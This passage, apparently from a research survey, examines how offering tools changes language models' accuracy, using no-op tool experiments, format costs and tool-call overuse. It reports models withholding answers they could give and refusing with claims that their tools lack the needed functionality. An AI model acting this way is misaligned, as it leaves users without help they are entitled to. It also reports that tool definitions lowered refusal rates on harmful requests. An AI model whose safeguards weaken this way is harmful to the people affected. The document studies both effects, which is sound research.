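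An earlier thread, *Google Gemini not provides response if tools are given*, reports the same problem with Gemini 1.0 Pro. The model named the US president when it had no tools. When it had a function for multiplying two numbers, it replied that the available tools lacked "the desired functionality". *The Gemini Pro function calling and normal question response do not work*, from another Google forum, quotes nearly the same reply. The multiplication tool was unrelated to the question, so suppression may not require a related tool. Paturi and colleagues tested only related tools.

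These are anecdotes about older models, taken from forums, where people post when something goes wrong. Someone who tried to reproduce Blackburn's problem found at first that the model worked normally, and later suspected the software library Blackburn used. The posted code does not show how Google's service presents functions to the model. Still, the reports describe the same kind of refusal that Flash-Lite gave, and in Blackburn's case the same kind of recovery after a successful call.

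#### Training to decline irrelevant tools

Developers train models not to call tools that don't fit the request, and this training could have also taught some models to withhold answers. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a common test of this skill, includes questions for which none of the available functions is suitable. According to Zeng and colleagues, a model passes if it either explains that the tool is irrelevant or replies in ordinary text without a call. A refusal therefore scores the same as a correct answer. By this standard, Flash-Lite would have passed about 92% of the trials in which it had an unneeded tool, even though it failed to answer 77% of the questions.

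The leaderboard's software even gives credit for failed attempts to use a tool. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, tested Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which usually wrote its calls in a format the software could not read. The model scored 100% on questions where it should have declined and 0% in every category that required a call.

Kovalenko and Redchych also showed that a model can easily learn to refuse. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a mixture that included public examples of tool use. About 780 of the examples contained phrases such as "my current capabilities are limited to the tools listed". Before this training, the model called a function on each of 400 simple questions that required one. Afterwards, it made no call on 374 of them, and in 255 of those cases it said it had no access to the tool it had just been given. When they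 filtered such refusals out of the training data, the model again made a call on all 400.

This failure differs from answer suppression because the trained model was refusing to use a suitable tool, and in most of the other 119 cases it worked out an answer in prose, which is close to what fallback requires. The experiment also does not reveal what data Google used, but it shows that a fairly small number of stock refusals can spread to requests where they make no sense.

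A later version of the training data included tools that matched the topic of a request but could not fulfil it, much like the tools in Paturi and colleagues' benchmark. The examples showed the model declining to call these tools, and the model's score for declining irrelevant functions rose from 75.0% to 89.6%. Since the leaderboard doesn't measure whether the model answers the user's question, a developer could raise this score in the same way without noticing that the model had started to withhold answers.

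This kind of training could have taught some models to treat a tool's scope as a limit, so the two explanations are compatible. It could also help explain why models differ so much, since each developer trains on different data. GPT-OSS 20B lost only 14 answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 171, so general ability does not explain the pattern. Testing the training explanation directly would require training two copies of a model on examples that differ only in whether an answer follows a declined tool call.

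### Other effects of having a tool available

Paturi and colleagues have not yet released their questions, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. But other research from 2026 confirms that merely having tools available can change a model's behaviour, though not always in the same direction.

In the closest parallel, Ma and colleagues gave two vision models the description of a crop-and-zoom tool but prevented them from running it. Qwen2.5-VL's average score over six sets of image questions fell from 48.4% without the description to 42.6% with it. When the model was free to use the tool, it scored 42.2%, so the description alone may account for most of the drop.

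The other model, Qwen3-VL, fell further, from 53.0% to 40.0%, but this drop is harder to interpret because its developers had trained it to use this tool. The experiment therefore took away a tool it had learned to rely on. When it could run the tool, it scored 61.2%, and it lost only about 1% of answers in cases where it made no call.

Irrelevant tools do not always hurt performance. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step mathematics problems, includes a condition with only distractor tools. On the main set of problems, models in this condition often scored nearly as well as models with the right tools, which suggests that they could still solve many of the problems by reasoning.

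Models refuse fewer harmful requests when they have tools available. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several settings. A system prompt that encouraged tool use but provided no tools had little effect on refusal rates. When the prompt also included tool definitions, refusal rates fell by 6 to 39 percentage points in all eight models, even though the models had been told to reply in conversation. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in ordinary conversation, 96% with the system prompt alone and 55% with the tools.

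The comparison is imperfect because Rodríguez and colleagues used a judge model to grade the conversational replies but counted calls to the harmful functions when tools were available. The drop in refusals also came from models making calls, whereas Flash-Lite mostly withheld answers without making any. Even so, the result suggests that tool definitions can matter more than a prompt written like an agent's instructions. The refusal rate of GPT-OSS 20B, one of the eight models, fell from 99.8% to 88.9%. It had lost almost no answers on Paturi and colleagues' easy questions, so the presence of tools can change a model's behavior in other ways even when it rarely suppresses answers.

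## What does going through tool calls cost when the tool returns nothing?

Paturi and colleagues showed that an unused tool can lower a model's score. An agent that calls a tool must also write a request in a fixed format, read the reply and then return to the question. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of these steps in *Are Tools All We Need?* by using a no-op tool, which returns nothing.

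### Four versions of the same test

Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and the larger Qwen3-32B, on HotpotQA and GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total, 72. The agents had a calculator for GSM8K. For HotpotQA, they could also search and read sentences and compare values, although the prompt already contained the relevant passages.

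Each model answered the questions under four conditions, and each condition adds one component to the one before:

1. Plain reasoning. The model has no tools and writes out its steps: half of 48 is 24, and 48 + 24 = 72. This is the no-tool control.
2. Function-call format. The model still has no tools, but its prompt follows the strict format of a tool-using agent.
3. No-op tool. The model can ask the calculator for 48 + 48/2, but gets back only a placeholder.
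4. Working tool. The same request returns 72.

| | Plain reasoning | Function-call format | No-op tool | Working tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 84.84% | 30.64% | 52.08% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 78.56% | 50.92% | 75.76% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 86.76% | 48.84% | 76.60% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.79% | 70.92% | 56.69% | 72.32% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.15% | 83.98% | 82.07% | 83.03% |
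| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.06% | 85.66% | 84.87% | 86.44% |

The difference between the last column and the first is the total effect of turning the model into an agent. It splits into three terms:

total gap = formatting + protocol + execution

Formatting is the change from plain reasoning to the function-call format. Protocol is the change from that format to the no-op tool, and execution is the change from the no-op tool to the working one. The intermediate scores cancel, so the three terms always add up to the total gap. For Qwen3-4B on GSM8K:

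−0.60 − 54.20 + 21.44 = −33.36 points

The new format barely lowered this model's score. Calling a tool that returned nothing lowered it by 54 points, and a working calculator restored only 21 of them. The drop from calling a tool that returns nothing (the protocol term) was also the largest loss on GSM8K for the other two models, at 28 points for Qwen3-32B and 38 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The execution term compares the working calculator with the no-op calculator, and most of its 21-point gain recovers points lost in the previous step. The gain therefore does not mean that a calculator would add 21 points to the base model.

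### A direct test of fallback

A placeholder contains no information about the question, so the best an agent can do after receiving one is fall back on its own reasoning. An agent that did this perfectly would score about as well with the no-op tool as with plain reasoning.

A no-op tool tests more clearly than other tools whether an agent can fall back on its own ability. A working tool fixes some answers the model would get wrong alone, which can offset the answers the agent loses, so a total gap near zero can hide many losses. A tool that returns a wrong answer gives the agent a reason to change its mind. The no-op tool gives the agent no new information, so when Qwen3-4B solved 85% of the GSM8K questions by itself but only 31% after calling the tool, it had failed to fall back.

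However, the agents had little freedom to avoid the calls. Zhang and colleagues required the agent to begin with a tool call when they collected data for a remedy they also tested. The main experiments appear to have required this too, since the agents averaged at least one call per question in every test of the no-op and working tools. The experiments therefore measure whether an agent can recover after a useless call, not whether it would have declined to make one.

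The instructions also discouraged recovery. The arithmetic agent's prompt tells it to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". An agent that obeyed could not finish Natalia's sum once the calculator had returned a placeholder. Its low score is still fallback failure because the scaffold is part of the agent, as it was in ChemCrow, whose designers instructed it to favour tools. But some of the 54 points reflect obedience to the prompt, and the same model might recover far more often if its instructions allowed mental arithmetic. The experiment has no condition that measures this difference.

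### The missing chain of thought

The two prompts also differ in the order of reasoning and answer. In the plain-reasoning condition, the model writes its steps first and then copies the result into its answer. The agent finishes with a structured record in which the answer comes before a "brief explanation". The agent's prompt has no instruction for or against reasoning in writing before the first call.

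Having to answer through a tool call can greatly lower a model's accuracy, as Fan (2026) found with hard competition mathematics in *Capacity, Not Format*. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of 100 problems when it reasoned freely. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote only the contents of the call, with no reasoning beforehand, and solved 10%. When the call was optional, it used the function on only 8 problems and solved 57% overall. In another test, GPT-4o scored 17% when it had to reply with a record containing only the answer, and 59% when the record also had a field for reasoning.

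A similar loss of reasoning probably explains part of the result on GSM8K. A model that has to call the calculator immediately must choose an expression before it has worked through the problem. It might enter 48/2 and report the result, 24, as the total. Zhang and colleagues sorted the working agent's failures by visible symptom. The most common was a calculation with too few steps, which accounted for 58% of Qwen3-4B's failures and 70% of Qwen3-32B's. Qwen3-32B averaged only 1.05 calls per question.

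In another test, the calculator returned the correct final answer whatever the agent asked. Qwen3-4B scored 89.2% and Qwen3-32B 93.4%, both slightly above plain reasoning. The models could therefore handle the call format and report a result correctly, and their trouble was in working out what to calculate.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.2% with this perfect calculator, compared with 90.7% without tools. The agent may have mistaken the final answer for the intermediate result it requested. For example, if it entered 48/2 and got 72, it might add 48 and answer 120. The unusual calculator would then be partly responsible for the drop, but the result still shows that an agent can receive the right answer and fail to report it.

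The format-only condition, which has an agent's format but no tool calls, should help separate these explanations. Qwen3-4B lost almost nothing in that condition. But Zhang and colleagues do not print the prompt for it, so it is unclear whether that prompt also put the answer before the reasoning. The protocol term therefore combines the obligation to call a tool, the ban on mental arithmetic, the effect of a useless reply, and possibly the loss of written reasoning.

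The third and fourth conditions differ only in the calculator's reply, so comparing them shows roughly how much the reply matters. Useful replies from the working calculator recovered 21 of the 54 points Qwen3-4B had lost, 25 of Qwen3-32B's 28, and 28 of GPT-4.1-mini's 38. For the two stronger models, most of the protocol term disappears when the calculator works, so much of what seems to be a fixed loss from calling tools comes from getting nothing back.

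### Why chained calculation suffers more than fact-finding

GPT-4.1-mini's results on HotpotQA show how small the cost can be:

−1.40 − 0.79 + 1.57 = −0.62 points

The total gap amounts to 11 answers out of 1,785, which is no evidence of a real difference.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast to the structure of the tasks. Each step of an arithmetic problem depends on earlier ones, so one wrong step usually makes the final answer wrong. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get four steps in a row right only 81% of the time. A mistake is less likely to spoil the answer to a factual question, since the agent may recognise the answer from part of the evidence or already know it.

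Work on other benchmarks fits this account. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares ordinary tool calls, which a model writes one at a time, with short programs that make several calls at once. The two methods did about equally well on short chains of calls, but ordinary calls fell 18.8 points behind on chains of 12 or more because each link required another turn from the model. *Help or Hurdle?* (2025) reports that when models received outside information through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, average scores fell by 1.4% on knowledge questions, 10.2% on reasoning and 17.0% on writing code. These drops include any harm from the information itself, so they are better evidence of which tasks lose the most than of how much tool calling alone lowers scores.

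The HotpotQA test also made it easier to do without the tool, because the passages stayed in the prompt and an agent whose search returned a placeholder could still read them. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B evidently did so, since each lost less than 2 points in the protocol step.

Qwen3-4B lost 14 points in the same step, so a weak enough model can lose points even on fact-finding tasks. Zhang and colleagues also asked each model to list the sentences it had relied on, and scored the list against the correct evidence from 0 to 100. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 48 with the format alone to 17 with the no-op tools, while Qwen3-32B's fell only from 50 to 47. After an empty search, the small model seems to have largely stopped using passages that were still in its prompt.

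### The added distractors are not the cause

Zhang and colleagues present their results as a finding about noisy questions. They asked each question in its original form and in four versions with extra sentences, such as background on how clip sales vary by season or a remark about someone else selling clips. The scores given earlier are averages over all five versions.

The original questions show the same failure, and on GSM8K the gap is even larger:

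| GSM8K | Plain reasoning, original questions | Working tool, original questions | Gap, original questions | Gap, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 91.0% | 51.2% | −39.8 | −33.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 77.6% | −16.4 | −15.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 93.2% | 75.4% | −17.8 | −14.1 |

The distractor sentences narrowed the gap between plain reasoning and the agents, because they lowered the plain-reasoning scores by a few points and left the agents' averages about the same. With only clean evidence, the Qwen3-4B agent's score rose just slightly, from 52.1% to 52.5%. The distractors make arithmetic somewhat harder for the base model, but the agents' losses do not depend on them.

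### Which answers the agents lost

For each question the working agent got wrong, Zhang and colleagues identified the earliest condition in which the model had missed it. Of Qwen3-4B's 1,198 wrong answers on GSM8K, 20.6% were already wrong with plain reasoning. Another 11.4% first went wrong with the function-call format, 58.7% with the no-op tool and 9.3% only with the working tool. The largest share of errors also first appeared with the no-op tool for Qwen3-32B (45.5%) and GPT-4.1-mini (44.6%). On HotpotQA, by contrast, 63% to 77% of the agents' errors were on questions the same model also missed without tools.

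The method shows where a failure occurs but does not prove its cause. An agent may miss the same question with both the no-op and the working calculator, but for different reasons. It might have nothing to report with the no-op, and report the result of an incomplete sum with the working calculator. Some answers also fall into the wrong category by chance, because a question that the model happens to miss early counts as an early failure.

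Combined with the total scores, these percentages reveal how many answers each agent kept, lost and gained:

| | Kept | Lost | Gained | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 1,185 | 951 | 117 | 55% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 1,825 | 460 | 69 | 80% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 1,860 | 408 | 55 | 82% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 1,223 | 112 | 68 | 92% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 1,421 | 81 | 61 | 95% |
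| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 1,464 | 90 | 79 | 94% |

On GSM8K, the agents lost between 7 and 8 answers for every one they gained, which is far too lopsided to be random variation. On HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini lost 90 answers and gained 79, a difference that chance alone could explain.

#### Capability overlap

The gains were few because the base models could already do most of the arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues looked at the GSM8K questions that the agent got right with the working calculator and wrong with the no-op tool. With plain reasoning, Qwen3-4B also solved 89.6% of these, the larger Qwen model 94.0% and GPT-4.1-mini 95.4%. The researchers call this capability overlap, meaning that the tool mostly supplied what the model could have produced itself.

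Plain reasoning solved 85%, 91% and 91% of all the GSM8K questions, so even a random selection of questions would show an overlap nearly as high as these percentages. The overlap mainly reflects how easy GSM8K was for these models, and does not show that the calculator was especially likely to help with questions they could already solve without it.

Out of 2,500 attempts by Qwen3-4B, 673 succeeded only because of the calculator, but just 70 of these were on questions that plain reasoning had missed. For Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini, the calculator made the difference on only 40 and 36 attempts that plain reasoning had missed. Because the calculator added so few correct answers beyond plain reasoning, even a modest loss from the tool-calling protocol would have put the agents behind.

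On HotpotQA the overlap was lower for the stronger models, at 67% for Qwen3-32B and 56% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both figures are well below the share of all questions these models solved alone, which suggests the tools sometimes helped with questions the models found hard. But the benefit was small, since the tools rescued fewer than 60 answers for each model.

### What a required format costs by itself

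The formatting step lowered GSM8K scores by 0.6 to 12.8 points, much less than the protocol step did. Independent studies have found drops of about this size, mostly in open or smaller models. They usually test JSON, a text format that labels each piece of data and that most tool calls use.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic questions either freely or in one of four formats. Requesting a format lowered the average score of all six open models, including drops of 5.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost nothing on average. Using software to force the output to follow the format exactly did little further harm. Of the 39 combinations of open model, task and format with a clear effect, 36 showed it when the format was only requested in the prompt.

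Lee and colleagues caution against applying their figures to function calling, where the format is part of the task. Their results are still relevant to the formatting step in the no-op experiment, because the model has no functions to call at that point.

Prompts that request a format are usually longer, and the extra length could itself lower scores. Fan controlled for this by writing equally detailed instructions that asked for ordinary prose. On the hard mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3% with a short prompt, 53.7% with the detailed prose instructions and 34.3% with JSON. JSON therefore lowered the score by 19 points beyond the effect of the longer instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

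Claude Haiku 4.5's score dropped from 88.7% to 52.5% in Fan's test, which seems to contradict Lee and colleagues. Much of the drop came from a limit on reply length, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. With a limit four times as high, Haiku scored 84.0%. Fan's JSON format was also unusually elaborate, with separate fields for known values, approach, steps and checks. With a simple format that had one field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%.

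Fan's explanation is that a model working near its limits has little capacity left for a complicated format. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that their chemistry agent had too much to keep track of. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four of Fan's models, requiring JSON changed no score by more than 4 points. Fan also cites a causal analysis in which Yuan and colleagues found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. A required format alone is therefore unlikely to explain losses of 28 to 54 points on grade-school arithmetic, unless it also stops the model from reasoning.

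#### Choosing tools in plain words

The format of tool calls can also affect which tool a model chooses. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) replaced JSON calls with a plain list of tools, and the model wrote yes or no next to each one. This raised the accuracy of tool choice by 18.4 points across ten models. *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026), a replication with 14 models, found a gain of 14.9 points, from 47.4% to 62.3%.

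In the replication, results varied widely around the average. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 43 points, GPT-5 gained less than 2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 34. Two models failed at nearly every JSON call and account for 627 of the 755 errors with that method. The other twelve gained about 8 points on average. The plain list also had a space for thinking and made the model consider every tool in turn, so the change of format may not explain the whole improvement. Both studies scored only the choice of tool. A wrong choice matters less when the model can answer the question without the tool and is able to fall back on doing so.

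### What long tool descriptions cost

Zhang and colleagues gave each of their agents at most four tools. Agents in companies may have thousands, and the model has to read a description of each one it is offered. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) puts the full set of descriptions at PayPal at 140,200 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). That would fill 70% of a 200,000-token limit before the user asks anything.

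Models choose tools less accurately as the prompt describes more of them. In *AgentFlux* (2025), raising the number of tools from 12 to 30 cut the tool-choice score of Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, from 16% to 10.4%. *TSCG* (2026) reports that small models' tool-call accuracy falls to between 0% and 49% when the prompt describes more than 15 tools in JSON. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) reports that as descriptions fill the prompt, wrong and malformed calls become more common and the share of cases with no call rises from 8% to 19%. The tasks in all three papers needed a tool, so the results don't show whether a crowded prompt also makes a model worse at recalling what it knows.

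A longer prompt alone seems to have little effect on average scores on ordinary questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's score on each benchmark moved by at most 0.9 points and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Some models' scores changed more. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on short factual questions, while a small Gemini model gained 8.5 on graduate-level science.

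Individual answers changed much more than the averages. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question, GPT-5.4 scored 26 points lower on the most affected tenth of questions, after a correction for random variation. Gains on other questions nearly cancelled the losses. On the questions that became much harder, 62% of the new errors were calculation mistakes. Long irrelevant text can therefore make an agent get particular questions wrong, especially those involving arithmetic, even when its total score hardly changes. Real tool descriptions could do more harm than nonsense words, because they also suggest what the model should do.

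In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted the tool descriptions and related instructions from two ready-made scaffolds, OpenCode and ZeroClaw, while keeping the rest of the loop. They ran two recent open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi-K2.6, in each scaffold on one set of graduate-level science questions and one of competition mathematics. The deletion raised average accuracy in three of four comparisons in OpenCode but lowered it in three of four in ZeroClaw. Whether describing tools reduces accuracy therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model, and sometimes the tools help.

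The clearest improvement came from Kimi-K2.6 in OpenCode, which attempted each of 30 competition problems four times. It got 104 of the 120 attempts right with tools and 116 without them. Without tools, it solved 29 problems on every attempt and never solved the remaining one. With tools, it solved all 30 at least once but was less consistent, so the tools may have helped it solve the remaining problem while making it less reliable on the other 29.

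## Why do models call tools for questions they can already answer?

The agents in the no-op experiment had to make at least one call, but agents that can choose also call tools on many questions they could answer alone. Zeng and colleagues measured this with 16 models on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. Problems it solved in at least half of those runs counted as simple for that model, and the rest as complex. Each model then attempted every problem eight more times with an optional Python interpreter.

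| Model | Simple, no tools | Simple, with tools | Change | Calls per simple problem | Change on complex problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.28% | 95.01% | −4.27 | 0.10 | +5.81 |
| Gemini 3 | 97.97% | 86.48% | −11.49 | 0.86 | +50.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99.29% | 94.18% | −5.11 | 0.98 | +11.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.58% | 39.43% | −49.15 | 0.70 | −14.36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.98% | 72.84% | +1.86 | 0.44 | +45.16 |
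| SimpleTIR-7B | 89.86% | 96.93% | +7.07 | 1.20 | +33.48 |

Fourteen of the 16 models scored lower on simple problems when they had the interpreter. Part of each drop may be because the simple problems were selected by their no-tool scores. Combining the simple and complex problems removes that effect. Over all the problems, GPT-5.2 fell from 95.3% to 91.5%, so most of its loss is real. Gemini 3 fell only from 85.2% to 83.0%, because its gains on complex problems offset most of its losses on simple ones.

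Claude Haiku 4.5 is a doubtful exception. Its scores imply that it solved only 36% of all the problems without tools, yet in Fan's tests it solved 88.7% of much harder competition problems. Its low no-tool score probably has a cause other than poor arithmetic, such as answers that were too long or that the grading software could not read.

The other exception, SimpleTIR-7B, is a small model whose developers trained it to reason with Python and filtered out training attempts that contained empty turns. It called the interpreter more than once per simple problem and still gained 7 points, so frequent calls do not necessarily lower a score.

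A model that rarely calls tools can still lose several points. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per simple problem, so at most a tenth of its attempts included one. Calls could explain its whole 4.27-point drop only if they turned a right answer wrong in more than 40% of those attempts. Otherwise, some of the drop came from attempts without calls, as happened with several models in Paturi and colleagues' tests.

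### Overuse with and without lost answers

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, had already proposed a way to measure overuse separately from accuracy:

overuse rate = share of questions the model can answer alone × share of those on which it calls a tool

On GSM8K, the rate was 66.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and 30.3% for Mistral-7B, two small open models. Mistral's rate is lower partly because it is weaker at arithmetic. It solved only about half of the problems alone, and the rate cannot exceed that share. Dividing each rate by the model's no-tool score gives a fairer comparison, in which Llama called a tool on about 80% of the problems it could solve alone and Mistral on about 60%.

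Neither model lost accuracy overall when given tools. Llama rose from 82.3% to 83.2%, and Mistral from 50.6% to 55.3%. On harder competition problems, however, GPT-4o-mini averaged 2.55 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 54.5%. The larger GPT-4o averaged 0.27 calls on the same problems and stayed at about 79%. These models are now old, but their results show that a model with a high overuse rate can lose a lot of accuracy or none.

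Qian and colleagues also published some of the unnecessary calls. In one, the model wrote that it needed code to ensure an accurate calculation, then used Python to compute 30 × 40 / 2. This looks like excessive caution about doing arithmetic without a tool.

Other tool calls come from habit rather than doubt about the answer. Qian and colleagues gave two ready-made agents, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 GSM8K problems that need no tools, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, sometimes to save results again for no reason. AgentGPT ran Python 16 times, and in one published case it called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer. These habits probably come from the scaffold as much as from the model.

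### Calls barely fall as knowledge rises

A model that called tools only when it needed them would make fewer calls on questions it could answer more reliably without them. To test whether models behave this way, Zeng and colleagues needed a finer measure of reliability than eight attempts per problem could give. They combined GSM8K with 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, and had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools. The share of correct answers estimates how reliably the model can answer from its weights, including by reasoning.

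They then sorted the problems by this share and counted calls in eight further runs with tools. The number of calls stayed roughly level as the share rose. Qwen3-8B still averaged 2.2 calls on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. Both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls on problems they solved less than 20% of the time without tools, where help would be most useful.

Tools raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy most on problems it solved 20% to 40% of the time without them, and lowered it on problems it solved more than about 80% of the time.

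Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a "knowledge epistemic illusion", in which models underestimate what they can do without tools. The flat call rate is consistent with this, but it would also appear if models called tools by default, without estimating their ability. The missing calls on the hardest problems suggest overconfidence instead. The experiment recorded the models' behaviour but not their estimates of how likely they were to succeed.

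GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 both called tools more often on simple AIME problems than on simple GSM8K problems. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem on GSM8K and 1.33 on AIME, while Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 and 1.92. GPT-5.2 solved more than 99% of both kinds without tools, so its extra calls seem to depend on how hard a problem looks rather than whether the model can solve it.

The number of tool calls also varies with the setup. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem in the 1,024-sample analysis but only 0.56 on simple GSM8K problems in the first experiment. Zeng and colleagues do not explain the difference.

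### Training that pays only for correct answers

Their second explanation concerns training. Developers often teach models to use tools by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. In the common version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so a correct answer reached with ten tool calls gets the same reward as one reached with none.

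Zeng and colleagues trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model in this way on competition-style mathematics, after the models had first imitated examples of tool use. On the AIME problems, with a limit of 16 turns, the 7B model went from 2.2 tool-calling turns per problem to 6.8 during the reinforcement learning.

That increase alone does not prove overuse, because some of the additional calls may have helped. AIME problems are hard for a 7B model. Before any of this training, the model solved 10% of the 2024 problems and 3% of the 2025 problems. Afterwards it solved 40% and 23%.

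Stronger evidence comes from training the 7B model further with a small penalty for each call added to the reward. It then averaged 1.7 calls across GSM8K and the two years of AIME problems, down from 5.1, while its accuracy fell by only about 1 point. On GSM8K alone, its average fell from 2.2 calls to 0.3 and its accuracy went from 92.3% to 92.4%, so nearly all of the calls it stopped making there had been redundant.

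Rewarding only correct answers had a less uniform effect on the 32B model. After training, it made more tool calls than the original model on AIME problems but fewer on GSM8K (0.5 per problem, down from 1.0). Overuse can therefore grow when the reward does not penalize calls, but it does not always do so.

### When a call is worth making

Zeng and colleagues connect their two explanations with a condition for when a model should call a tool:

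P(correct with the tool) − P(correct without it) > (λ / R) × extra cost of the tool

Suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 0.05 for each tool call. A call that raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 99% increases the expected reward, because the gain of 0.09 is larger than the penalty. A call that raises it from 99% to 99.5% lowers the expected reward, because the gain is only 0.005.

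If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and any gain, however small, justifies a call. When the gain is also zero, the model gets the same reward whether or not it calls the tool. A zero λ therefore explains redundant calls well, because the reward does nothing to discourage them.

It does not explain calls that lower accuracy. If a tool reduces the chance of success from 99% to 95%, the gain is −4 points, so the condition is not met even when calls are free. A model that applied the condition correctly would answer directly. Yet in Zeng and colleagues' first experiment, three of the four models that had learned tool use by reinforcement learning lost 5 to 9 points on simple problems. To the extent that calls caused these losses, the models must have acted as if the gain were larger than it was.

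A model can misjudge the gain from a tool call by underestimating its accuracy without the tool or overestimating its accuracy with it. Zeng and colleagues suggest that models do both, but either error alone can lead to a harmful call. In the example, a model would call the tool if it put its accuracy without the tool at 90%. It would also call if it estimated that accuracy correctly but put its accuracy with the tool at 99.9%. A harmful call is therefore not enough to show that a model underestimates its own knowledge.

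A model may also not estimate, for each question, whether a call is worthwhile. If it learned to call tools on hard problems, where calls usually help, it could keep calling them on easy ones. It would then not be using the condition to decide, even though the condition still describes what it should do.

#### Telling a model that calls are expensive

A prompt that describes calls as expensive acts like an increase in λ. A model that could judge the gain from each call would respond by dropping the least useful calls first. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with six open models on 2,250 tasks. The tasks come in 15 kinds, including arithmetic, looking up facts and predicting a program's output, and each can be solved with one tool. Each kind has easy, medium and hard versions, and the hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the billions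 and questions about invented places.

When the prompt described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly, the models made an average of 0.55 fewer calls per easy task and 0.35 fewer per hard task. Accuracy fell by 6.3 points on easy tasks and 11.1 on hard ones. The models were somewhat selective, cutting more calls where they needed tools less, but they also gave up many calls they needed, as the misjudgement account predicts.

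Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Qwen3-32B made 2,404 calls with a neutral prompt and 2,394 with this instruction. Some calls were necessary even on easy tasks, since the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, solved only 37% of those tasks without tools.

### Information about need that does not reach the decision

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, examined the internals of four small open models to find where the decision to call a tool goes wrong. The models answered 4,000 arithmetic problems with a calculator available, and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with a search tool available. Cheng and colleagues counted a tool as unnecessary for a question if the model answered correctly in all ten of its runs without tools, and as necessary if it failed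 at least once.

They report how often need and behaviour disagreed, either because the model called an unnecessary tool or because it failed to call a necessary one. Their counts also reveal how often each model called in the two situations:

| Model | Questions | Called when necessary | Called when unnecessary | Mismatches, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Arithmetic | 76% | 45% | 41.7% |
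| Qwen3-4B | Arithmetic | 30% | 15% | 26.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 26% | 14% | 38.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Arithmetic | 25% | 31% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | TruthfulQA | 32% | 18% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | TruthfulQA | 40% | 34% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 43% | 21% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TruthfulQA | 26% | 17% | 32.8% |

In seven of the eight rows, the model called the tool more often when it needed it. Calls therefore depend on need more than Zeng and colleagues' results suggest, but only weakly. Qwen3-8B showed the clearest overuse, calling the calculator on 1,526 arithmetic problems that it had solved in all ten attempts. On arithmetic, the other three models more often made the opposite mistake of not calling the tool when they needed it.

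Under the strict definition of need, a question that a model gets right nine times out of ten counts as needing a tool, whether or not the tool would help. A search on a common misconception, for example, may return the misconception. Some of the decisions not to call a tool may therefore have been sensible. This objection applies less to the unnecessary calls.

#### Reading need from a model's internal states

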